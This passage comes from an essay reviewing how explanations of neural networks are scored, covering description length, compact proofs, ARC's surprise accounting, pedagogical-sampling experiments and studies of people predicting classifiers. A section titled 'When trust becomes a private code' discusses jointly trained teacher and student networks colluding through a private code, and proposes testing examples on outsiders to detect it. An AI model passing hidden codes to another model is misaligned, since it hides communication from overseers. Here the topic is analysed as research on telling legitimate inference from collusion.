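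In one experiment on a question-answering dataset, the learner received hints about which paragraphs to read. The hints helped a pretrained model most partway through learning and less towards the end. This partly explains why earlier studies, which measured only final performance, concluded that breaking these questions into smaller ones helped little.

To score explanations of a model, this test has to replace the dataset's labels with the target model's outputs and count the explanation towards the total, since Perez and colleagues did not count the help. It also has to deal with leakage, because the annotators knew the right answer when they wrote their reasons, and the learner saw a reason with every input it had to classify.

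The code length also depends on the learning algorithm, so Perez and colleagues compare only lengths produced by the same one. To reduce this dependence, they trained ten kinds of model on the sentence pairs and used whichever gave the shortest code for each block of examples. Recording these choices added only about 27 bits.

### Describing a network's activations

Description length can also score explanations of a network's insides. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations, the numbers it computes between layers, as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers usually prefer autoencoders that use few features at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. If L₀ features out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, the description takes at most about

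L₀(B + log₂ D) bits.

For one autoencoder trained on the language model GPT-2, L₀ = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits per token.

The other extreme is a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D where their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still needs fewer bits, but the difference is much smaller.

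The comparison omits the bits needed to describe the dictionary and the 7% of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder fails to recover. At 8 bits per number, GPT-2's dictionary would take about 154 million bits, which the savings would offset after some 39,000 tokens. The savings from a dictionary of all possible texts could never offset its size, so that dictionary would score far worse under a full two-part code than it does here.

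Ayonrinde and colleagues had more encouraging results with handwritten digits. They trained several autoencoders to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. Those with few active features learned something close to whole digits, while those with many learned small fragments. The one with the shortest description fell in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

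Counting bits can also discourage needless features. Suppose features A and B each occur 10% of the time, independently. An autoencoder could replace them with three features, "only A", "only B" and "both". This scores better under a rule that rewards sparsity, because the average number of active features falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If A and B always occurred together, the combined feature would halve the description length.

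The formula describes activations, which limits its use for teaching. A feature can help reconstruct activations without helping anyone predict an output, so researchers have to test separately whether it helps with prediction.

### Proofs scored by length and tightness

A sceptical learner may want a guarantee along with an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small transformers into proofs of their minimum accuracy. Each model received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. A proof guarantees that the model's true accuracy, s, is at least b, and the proof's tightness is b/s. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

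The models attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one just below it, then copy what they attend to. A proof that doesn't use this has to run the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, the "cubic" proof checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers and assumes the worst case for the rest. "Sub-cubic" proofs simplify further.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
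|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder error bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

(The accuracies are averages over 151 trained models.)

For a learner who only wants to predict outputs, the one-line explanation "it returns the largest number" is almost perfect. The proof shows how far the learner can trust it, because anyone who always predicts the largest number is guaranteed a simulation accuracy of at least b. The cubic proof provides this guarantee with about four million times less computation than running every input, and the guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower.

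The guarantees weaken because a proof must assume that every part it can't explain does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases compound as they pass through the model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how this happens in a larger network. It builds a proof from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. If a layer can magnify differences by a factor of K, then

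error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error.

With K = 2, an error of 0.01 can grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if no layer adds any new error. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gives useful bounds for individual layers of one type but not for the whole model.

Some of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this helped. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, the crosscoder trained this way retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, while an ordinary crosscoder retained 10%.

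### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported the work on compact proofs, thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the main objection is that a proof must rule out every accidental interaction between parts, and a lack of structure is very hard to prove. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for example, but that is the sensible estimate until someone finds a pattern. ARC therefore accepts explanations that assume there is no further structure until someone points it out, and scores them by

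total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits, so they can be added, unlike a proof's length and its tightness.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves of seven gates each, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

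| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs now takes log₂(4/3) bits to encode. The NOT gates make the two halves more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.1%. Describing this effect takes 15 bits and shortens the encoding of the outputs by barely more than that. The last seven bits of the explanation state that one half is the exact negation of the other, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

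A learner doesn't need any of that just to predict this circuit. Without an explanation, a learner that has seen n outputs, all TRUE, might give the next TRUE a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Its total surprise over all 256 outputs is then log₂ 257, or about 8 bits. Even the perfect explanation takes 23 bits, so its net saving is negative. "It always outputs TRUE" would teach the outputs in fewer bits than any account of the gates, but ARC can't accept it because it only restates what needs explaining. ARC wants to know why a network behaves as it does in order to check how it would behave in untested situations.

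The bits in the table also depend on how likely each alternative was assumed to be beforehand. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely. If nine gates in ten were ORs, it would take 0.15 bits. A real network has no obvious set of alternatives to compare it with.

ARC's researchers have since turned to a different standard. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes their "matching sampling principle". They conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate something about a network, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

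### What should the bits describe?

Autoencoders shorten the description of a network's activations, while Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, shorten the description of its parameters. They split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts, so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. They don't think either description is ultimately the right one. People want to understand the computation, the steps that turn inputs into outputs, and a short list of weights can still produce complicated steps. They say nobody yet has a principled, general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

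They also show that a short description can be useless. Suppose a researcher invents a separate set of weights for each training input, chosen to give the right output on that input. Each description then needs only one part and is perfectly accurate, but together the parts form a lookup table that doesn't help with new inputs or reveal how the model works. Prequential coding would detect this, because a learner's predictions wouldn't improve on the next input. So would a two-part code that counted the bits needed to describe the parts.

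Bushnaq and colleagues rule it out differently. They require the output to stay nearly the same no matter which combination of supposedly unneeded parts is removed for a given input. Their own decomposition only partly passes this test. The KL divergence between the original and altered models' output probabilities was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removal, and 40.2 after 320 steps. They suspect that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, since it can exclude descriptions that work in almost every case anyone cares about.

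Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, want an explanation to describe the parts and how they fit together, and they add a charge for making sense of the parts:

description length = bits for the parts and their wiring + bits for interpreting the parts.

Rearranging a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it saves more bits in the first term than it adds to the second. If a new arrangement saves 300 bits of structure but its parts take 400 more bits to explain in human terms, the old arrangement was better.

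### When people can't use the shortest code

The second term is there because a concise description isn't necessarily easy for a person to interpret, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge. This is the main objection to scoring explanations in bits. They reply that researchers can choose a code with shorter code words for the kinds of structure people find easier, so that compression favours explanations people understand. The argument is valid, but it requires knowing in advance what people find easy, which is the question in dispute.

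A prequential score doesn't require this, because the code comes from the learner's own predictions. Given the one-page program for the pseudo-random generator, a learner with a computer would save almost one bit per output, while a person with only a pencil would save nothing. The person's net score would then be minus the length of the page in bits.

This answers the objection for the bits an explanation leaves unexplained, but those bits are awkward to measure with people. A single answer that gives the correct output a probability of 0.1% adds 10 bits, more than a third of what "620" saved over 100 applicants. People also can't forget an explanation, so a researcher needs new participants for each one.

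The explanation's own length is harder to put in the learner's terms. Without the prior agreement that let the explainer send "620" in only 10 bits, the explainer might have to write "Approve 620 and above", which takes 147 bits in ASCII. The explanation would then need about 870 more applicants to save as many bits as it uses, although it takes only a few seconds to read. A code based on what the reader expects would shorten the message, since readers of English can often guess what comes next, but the message's length still wouldn't measure the effort of reading it. A researcher could count reading time instead, but would then have to decide how many bits of surprise each minute should count as.

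## Experiments on how people teach and learn from chosen examples

A learner that takes examples at face value has to see an applicant at 619 refused and one at 620 approved before it can be sure of the bank's cut-off. A person might need to see only the approval. If someone who knows the cut-off could have shown you any applicant and picked the one at 620, you would probably guess that approval starts there. Psychologists call it pedagogical sampling when a teacher picks examples to lead a learner to the right conclusion instead of drawing them at random.

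Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman built a model of such teaching in 2008. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, give the full version. For an example d and a concept h,

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h),

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and P(h) is the learner's prior belief in h. The power α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random from the true examples. At α = 1 the teacher picks each example in proportion to the belief in h that it would produce, and as α grows the teacher settles on the best one. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout.

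Each equation depends on the answer to the other, so the calculation has to start from a initial guess, usually what a learner would see with no teacher. It then applies the two equations in turn until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices resemble the result, not that people go through these steps in their heads.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the bank's cut-off is 600, 700 or 800, and the learner considers all three equally likely. The teacher may show the learner one approved applicant, with a score of 650, 750 or 850.

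The learner begins by assuming a random draw from the approved applicants. The probability of drawing 850 is then 1 if the cut-off is 800, ½ if it is 700, and ⅓ if it is 600. A learner who sees 850 therefore weighs the three cut-offs in the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓, which makes 800 the most likely at 55%. A learner who sees 750 rules out 800, weighs 700 and 600 in the ratio ½ : ⅓, and gives 700 a probability of 60%.

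The teacher favors examples that lead the learner to assign a higher probability to the right answer. To teach 700, the teacher can show 750, after which the learner would assign 700 a probability of 60%, or 850, after which the learner would assign it 27%. With α = 1, the teacher shows 750 about 69% of the time. To teach 600, the teacher shows 650, 750 and 850 about 63%, 25% and 11% of the time.

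In the second round, the learner expects these choices. After the learner sees 850, the weights are 1 : 0.31 : 0.11, so the probability of 800 rises to 70%. After 750, the weights for 700 and 600 are 0.69 : 0.25, so the probability of 700 is 73%.

| Cut-off | Applicant shown | Learner takes it at face value | Round 1 | Round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 850 | 33% | 55% | 70% | nearly 100% |
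| 700 | 750 | 50% | 60% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 600 | 650 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The percentages are the learner's belief in the right cut-off. With α = 2, the second round would already give 83% and 86%.)

A learner who takes examples at face value would also have to see 650 refused to be certain that the cut-off is 700. When the same reasoning is applied to all 1,000 scores, "620 approved" can replace two examples. Recursive teaching, which removes functions from the class in layers, produces the same one-example lesson. Encoding that example takes about 11 bits, almost as few as naming the cut-off.

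### Corners, extremes and switches

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a "rectangle game". The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points, which the computer labels as inside or outside, and the learner guesses the rectangle from these points. Each student played without a real partner. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points marked by the 18 students who taught were in the corners, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. By the same measure, 97% of their outside points were close to the rectangle's edge.

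Learners who heard that a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners. Learners who had picked their own points showed no such preference. This result is suggestive, but the groups differed both in who picked the points and in what they believed about them.

A second experiment varied separately how the examples were picked and what learners were told about it. Twenty-eight students each picked three of 27 lines of varying length to teach someone the range of lengths. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, although random draws would give mostly medium ones. Another 84 people then each saw three lines, either picked by those students or drawn at random. Half of each group were told that a teacher had picked the lines, and half that they were random. People told that a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of new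 lines as belonging to the category. Since only what they were told differed, their belief about how the lines were picked must have changed what they inferred.

In a third experiment, 86 students taught or learned which of three events caused which others. The teachers could demonstrate two interventions, chosen from six possible pairs. For each of three causal patterns, the share of teachers who chose each pair correlated with the model's prediction, with coefficients from 0.94 to 0.97.

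The model described teachers better than it described learners. When learners saw one point inside the rectangle and one outside, only those who had already been teachers put the inside point near a corner. In the causal task, learners who had taught first showed all four predicted effects, and the other learners showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they would choose, so they don't have to work it out.

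### Demonstrations meant to teach

People also teach by doing a task in front of someone. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, applied the model to demonstrations, where the example is a path across a grid and the concept is the path's goal. They asked 60 people to reach one of three goals. Half were paid for reaching it and half for how well a partner who watched would do. For two of the goals, the model predicts that teachers will avoid a route that could also lead to another goal. People showing the task took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it. The clearer route was not strictly necessary, because reaching the goal by any route shows where it is.

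In a harder version, tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player points. People doing the task walked efficiently to the end. People demonstrating it made detours over the safe colours and often stepped back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task.

Ho and colleagues then gave both kinds of path to a standard algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour. The algorithm treats each path as an attempt to do the task, not as teaching, but it still recovered the rewards more accurately from the teaching paths. So well-chosen examples can help even a learner that doesn't take the teacher's intentions into account. The experiment with lines shows a separate effect, where the learner infers more from the same examples.

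### What the teacher leaves out

That stronger inference can mislead the learner when the teacher chooses carelessly, because the learner also draws conclusions from the examples the teacher didn't choose. If the bank's cut-off is 600 but a careless employee shows an applicant at 850, a face-value learner gives the true cut-off a probability of 33%. The learner from round two gives it 8%, and will probably predict that the bank refuses applicants at 650 and 750.

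Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, found this effect in young children. They built a toy with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, musical notes and a mirror. A helpful teacher who knew about all four would show them all, so a child who is shown only the squeaker has reason to think there is nothing else to find. The researchers gave 85 preschoolers different introductions to the toy and then left them to play.

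| Before the child played | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| An adult taught the squeaker | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| The adult taught it, then broke off to do something else | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| The adult seemed to find it by accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| The adult showed no function | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children seemed to consider whether the adult had been able to show everything. An adult who had to leave might have had more to show, and one who found the squeaker by accident might not have known about the rest.

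A second experiment, with 64 children, varied who the lesson was for. Children found an average of 0.50 other functions after being taught directly and 0.75 after overhearing a lesson to another child, but 1.31 after overhearing one to their parent. The model predicts this if children assume that another child knows about as much as they do and so needs the same lesson, while an adult may need a different one. Children may also have paid less attention to a lesson for a parent, though they learned the squeaker equally well in both cases.

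Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated part of the experiment with a new toy and 148 preschoolers. Children who had a lesson again tried fewer kinds of action, 4.44 compared with 6.16 when the adult broke off. If the child discovered a function alone and the adult then said that this was how to play with the toy, the figure was 5.75. The children still spent about half their time on the function the adult had endorsed, but they kept exploring. (The evidence on how many other functions they found was weaker, and the researchers replaced ten children who wouldn't or couldn't discover a function, so those who remained may have been keener explorers.)

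This suggests that explaining a model with a few well-chosen examples could make people less likely to look for exceptions. A learner who tries some inputs before the explainer steps in might be more willing to keep looking, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Human lessons and the smallest teaching sets

A learner who trusts the teacher can learn from fewer examples than the theorems require for a learner who takes examples at face value. Shafto and colleagues count six examples needed to identify a rectangle with certainty, two inside it and four just outside. A learner who knows the teacher is helping can make a strong guess from only two.

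The saving can be larger for rules that combine conditions. Suppose a bank looks at 20 yes-or-no features and approves everyone who meets five particular conditions. Two approved applicants who match on those five features and differ on the other 15 show that the 15 don't matter. To learn that all five conditions are necessary, a face-value learner must also see five refused applicants, each failing a different condition and meeting the other four, for a total of seven examples. A learner who trusts the teacher needs only the first two, since a helpful teacher would have made the applicants differ on any feature that didn't matter. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) prove that with a suitable form of cooperation, two examples are enough for rules of this kind, however many features there are.

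People don't always teach with the smallest set of examples that would work in theory. For a cut-off on a line, that set is the pair on either side of it. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) watched people teach a cut-off to a robot and found three strategies. One fits "curriculum learning", which starts with easy cases and moves on to harder ones. They suggest that a teacher who does this tries to reduce the learner's expected error after every example, not only at the end of the lesson. That would make sense if the lesson might stop at any time.

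Teachers may also avoid the boundary when neighbouring cases look alike. An earlier experiment by Avrahami and colleagues used shapes that were hard to tell apart, and people preferred examples well inside the category. The model of Shafto and colleagues produces a similar pattern once it allows for mistakes in perception. Zhu gives the same reason for showing 600 and 640 to someone who confuses 619 with 620.

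Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, studied richer concepts by asking 40 people to teach four rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits", with as many examples as they liked. Most lessons were short, and none had more than 13 examples. Teachers often wrote a string that fitted the rule and then changed it slightly so that it didn't, as with 12345 and 1234. Such a pair rules out many similar rules, but it can't rule out every rule with an odd exception, so these teachers were relying on the learner to prefer simple rules.

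About 7% of the labels were wrong, which could affect a trusting learner more than a cautious one. Human learners also came up with rules the teachers hadn't thought of. Some who saw lessons on the five-digit rule decided the digits had to be in increasing order.

Ouyang and Frank then built two learning programs. One treated the strings as random, while the other used a model of how a helpful teacher chooses. In the most striking case, the second program gave the correct rule a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the first. At worst the two did equally well. But each task had only three candidate rules, so assigning them equal probabilities would have given the correct rule one-third, more than the first program's 0.25. The programs also drew possible lessons from those people had written, to avoid searching through all possible strings.

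### Neural networks as teachers

A program that chooses examples for people must be designed or trained to choose ones that people can interpret. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, studied this with two small neural networks, a teacher and a student. When they trained the two together to get the right answers, the pair could end up with any code that worked, so in principle a picture of a giraffe could come to stand for "dog". They instead trained the student on random true examples first, then trained the teacher to suit that fixed student. This is roughly one round of the recursion.

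Separately trained and jointly trained teachers produced very different lessons. One task was to teach a concept such as "red" with pictures of shapes that also varied in size, outline and border. The sensible lesson is two pictures that share only the colour. Separately trained teachers chose such pairs 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random selection, and jointly trained teachers never chose them. In a task with categories of animals, separately trained teachers always followed the sensible strategy, while jointly trained teachers followed it at most 20% of the time.

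The experiments with people found much smaller differences. With examples from a separately trained teacher, people classified new shapes correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for random examples and 50% for guessing. In a task about line lengths that clustered around two values, people got 18% of concepts entirely right with the teacher's examples, compared with 8% with random ones. Many seemed to expect a single cluster, so they took the two lines they saw as the ends of one range. In the shapes task, people tended to give too much weight to colour. The teacher had adapted to a student network that didn't share these expectations.

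Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch compared how well people learned from chosen examples only with how well they learned from random ones. They did not give people the jointly trained teacher's examples, so the idea that people would learn less from those is based on how odd the examples looked. The results also date from 2017 and involve small networks that had no information about people.

### When trust becomes a private code

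A teacher and learner trained together can satisfy the teaching equations perfectly. So can any table that pairs each concept with its own example, because a learner who knows the table is certain of the answer, and the teacher then has no better example to choose. The equations alone can't distinguish sensible trust from collusion, in which the teacher passes on the answer through a private code.

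The recursion rules out such codes largely through its starting point. If it starts from true examples, a false one has probability zero in every round, so a giraffe can never come to mean "dog". The starting point can also rule out codes that use only true examples. For the bank that approves two neighbours out of four applicants in a ring, the non-clashing code used "1 approved" to mean {1,2}. In the recursion, that example fits {4,1} equally well, so the learner stays at 50% after any number of rounds. The code could equally have used "1 approved" to mean {4,1}, and a newcomer can't tell which meaning the others chose.

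By contrast, a newcomer can work out what "620 approved" means by asking why a helpful teacher would pick that applicant. It is therefore reasonable to call an inference legitimate if a new learner could reach it from ordinary assumptions about examples and teachers, and a private code if the learner needs the table. One way to check is to try the examples on people who took no part in the training.

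(Starting from true examples isn't enough if teacher and student can then drift together. When Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch trained the student on random examples first and then trained both networks jointly, the lessons were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start.)

The assumptions about the teacher also have to be true. The teacher must know the concept, want the learner to get it right, be free to choose the examples, and know roughly what the learner already believes. A bank that wants to hide an embarrassing exception fails the second condition, and its customers would do better to infer nothing from its choice of examples. Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate α from a teacher's past examples, and so decide how much to trust the next one.

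### From three cut-offs to a large model

All of these experiments used concepts simple enough for the researchers to list the alternatives. The computer version of the rectangle game had 196 rectangles, and the causal task had 12 diagrams. Teacher and learner also mostly knew what kind of answer to expect. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) found that a cooperating pair that adapts after each example reaches the answer considerably faster than an ordinary Bayesian learner. Its main analysis assumes that both sides agree on how examples relate to hypotheses and that the teacher knows the learner's prior beliefs. Nobody can list the functions a person considers possible for a large neural network, let alone how likely the person finds each one. The line-length task shows how much can go wrong when a teacher misjudges something as basic as the number of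 clusters.

The calculations also grow quickly. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, chose documents to teach a topic model, a program that groups words into themes. In Bayesian teaching, the teacher picks examples by the probability that a modelled learner will infer the target from them, so the teacher has to consider everything the learner might infer instead. For ten words and three topics, this required summing 59,049 terms. Approximations let Eaves and Shafto search 1,000 film synopses for the one that best taught a "war" topic, and the method picked *Apocalypse Now*. The two synopses that were most probable under the topic model were unrelated to war.

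Eaves and Shafto's simulated learners gained most from chosen documents when they saw very few documents. With three topics, learners did better with three chosen documents than with three random ones, but with four documents they did about equally well either way. Eaves and Shafto expect the advantage to persist over more documents when there are more topics and each document covers fewer of them, so the same might be true for a complicated model. But the learner in that test was a program that was given the number of topics in advance.

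Most of the experiments with people also measured something other than simulation gain. Shafto and colleagues checked whether people's choices and guesses matched the researchers' model, and Bonawitz and colleagues counted what children did with a toy. When Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch measured accuracy, they compared chosen examples with random ones rather than with no examples, and the difference was five or ten percentage points.

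The biggest difference between these experiments and explaining a neural network may be what the teacher knows. The students who chose the points could see the whole rectangle, so a learner could reasonably infer something from the points they left out. A program that picks examples to explain a neural network can run the network on any input, but not on every input. If it shows no exceptions, it may only have failed to find them. If one input in 10,000 is an exception, a program that tests 10,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of missing every exception.

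## Experiments with people who predict a trained model

People who have to predict a neural network tend to start from their own judgement. Someone asked what an image classifier will call a photograph of a barn will probably see a barn and answer "barn". That is sensible if the classifier is usually right, but it fails on the classifier's mistakes, which are often what a user most needs to predict. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) call this habit belief projection. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, they tested whether well-chosen explanations could weaken it.

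Their target model was ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In each of 150 trials, participants saw a photograph and two labels and chose the label they thought the network had given. One label was always the true one. The network had chosen it in 50 trials and the other label in 100. Participants knew that the network sometimes made mistakes, but they never found out whether their predictions were right.

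### Explanations chosen with a modelled learner

Some participants also saw four example photographs, two for each label. Yang and colleagues used a program to stand in for the participant so that they could choose these examples by Bayesian teaching. The program was ResNet-50 with a new last layer that can learn a category from two examples. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, places each category's centre near the average of its two examples, and compares how well the new photograph fits the two categories.

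Suppose the network has called a barn a flagpole. The modelled learner might give "flagpole" a probability of 0.9 after seeing one set of four photographs and 0.2 after seeing another. The researchers searched about a million sets for each photograph. For the "helpful" condition, they chose sets that led the modelled learner to give the network's answer a probability above 0.8. For a comparison condition, they chose sets whose probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

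Other participants saw heat maps, which applied the same idea to pixels. The researchers masked each photograph in 1,000 random ways, ran the network on every masked version, and averaged the masks. A mask counted for more if the network still gave its answer a high probability.

*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2021) points out that an inaccurate model of the learner leads to confusing explanations. The modelled learner in this experiment used the target model's own features and treated both labels as equally likely beforehand, so it lacked belief projection, the habit that the explanations were supposed to correct.

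### Cases where the network was right or wrong

The control group saw only the photograph and the two labels.

| Simulation accuracy | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and heat maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Network right (50 trials) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network wrong (100 trials) | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Someone who recognised every photograph and assumed that the network did too would score 100% in the first row, 0% in the second and 33% overall. People in the control group tended to assume this, and the explanations reduced that tendency.

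But people given explanations predicted more mistakes whether or not the network had made one. Their odds of predicting a mistake were about 1.6 times the control group's when the network was wrong, and about 1.5 times when it was right. The explanations mostly made people more suspicious of the network in general, and did little to help them tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

The overall gain of five points therefore depends on the test having two network mistakes for every correct answer. If the same rates held in a test where the network was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower simulation accuracy from 80% to 75%. They would have no net effect if the network were right on about 64% of the test items. In the actual test, someone who recognised every photograph and always chose the *wrong* label would have scored 67%, higher than the group with explanations.

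The full experiment had 631 participants in 15 conditions, which let Yang and colleagues separate the effects of the heat maps from those of the examples. The heat maps caused participants' suspicion of the network, improving predictions when it was wrong and worsening them when it was right. Helpful examples led to better predictions than the comparison sets when the network was right, but had no clear effect when it was wrong. Showing examples of either kind was not significantly better than showing none.

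The results also varied with how well people knew the categories. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, so they expect the network to do the same. They were especially poor at predicting its mistakes on such pairs, though heat maps weakened this effect. Examples helped most with unfamiliar pairs that the network got right, such as two similar breeds of terrier.

Leakage is a problem for all these results. The researchers chose both kinds of explanation to fit the output that participants had to predict, and participants could see the explanations while predicting. For example, a heat map made for "flagpole" will tend to highlight the pole, which can hint at the answer.

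### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, gave similar explanations to seven radiology residents and one medical student, for a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. For each of eight X-rays, participants made their own diagnosis, studied four chosen examples with heat maps, saw a heat map of the X-ray itself, and predicted the model's diagnosis. They predicted six of the eight correctly on average, and nobody got fewer than five. The model was wrong on half of the X-rays, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the model would agree would have got only four.

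This is encouraging, but nobody made predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't measure a simulation gain. The heat maps also leaked much of the model's answer. They showed the probability of a collapsed lung that the model had calculated for each pixel, and the model bases its prediction on those same probabilities, so a bright patch nearly reveals the answer.

The participants then saw the model's verdicts on 16 more X-rays and decided whether they would certify it for similar cases. They certified it for 46 of 64 correct verdicts and 25 of 64 wrong ones. Half of these X-rays came with examples and a heat map, and half with only a heat map. Folke and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. Participants mostly certified the model when they agreed with its diagnosis, which they could have done without any explanation.

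### How people read a heat map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a formula for how a heat map changes someone's prediction. They suggest that people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each answer:

P(class | map, image) ∝ P(class | image) · exp(−λ(1 − s)).

P(class | image) is what the person would predict without a map. The similarity s measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the map matches the person's own map for that class. λ sets how strongly differences between the two maps count.

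Suppose people think there is a 70% chance that the network will label an image "toaster" and a 30% chance of "quill". The heat map has a similarity of 0.3 to what they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to what they would draw for a quill. With λ = 4, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 30% to 76%.

The researchers tested the formula on 89 photographs, 59 of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. A control group of 41 people predicted the network's answers without maps, and 46 others predicted them with maps. Another 137 people outlined the regions that would justify each label. Without maps, people expected the network to be right 73% of the time. Maps raised people's accuracy in predicting the network's answers by about 14 percentage points on photographs the network got wrong and lowered it by about 3 on those it got right. The average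 gain per photograph was 8 points, but people did worse with the map on 33 photographs.

The formula's predicted accuracy on each photograph correlated at 0.86 with people's actual accuracy. Part of this correlation is expected, because the formula starts from the control group's answers to the same photographs. But the formula predicted people's responses significantly better than those answers did alone.

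It also suggests how an accurate heat map can mislead. If a network gives the right answer because of an odd part of the picture, its map won't resemble what a person would draw for that answer, so the person may switch to the wrong answer. But to use the formula on new images, researchers would need people to draw on each one.

### Predicting without the explanation in view

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal avoided this leakage by testing people on different inputs from the ones explained. They recruited 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice, and collected 2,166 predictions of two classifiers' outputs. One classifier predicted whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

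Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the model's outputs on the same new inputs again. In the other half of the study, the counterfactual simulation test, participants predicted the model's outputs on altered inputs, again first without explanations and then with them.

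| Change in accuracy (points) | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Similar known cases | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Steps that would flip the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
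| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

(The first two columns and the last two divide the same predictions in different ways. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and bold marks the results that are statistically significant.)

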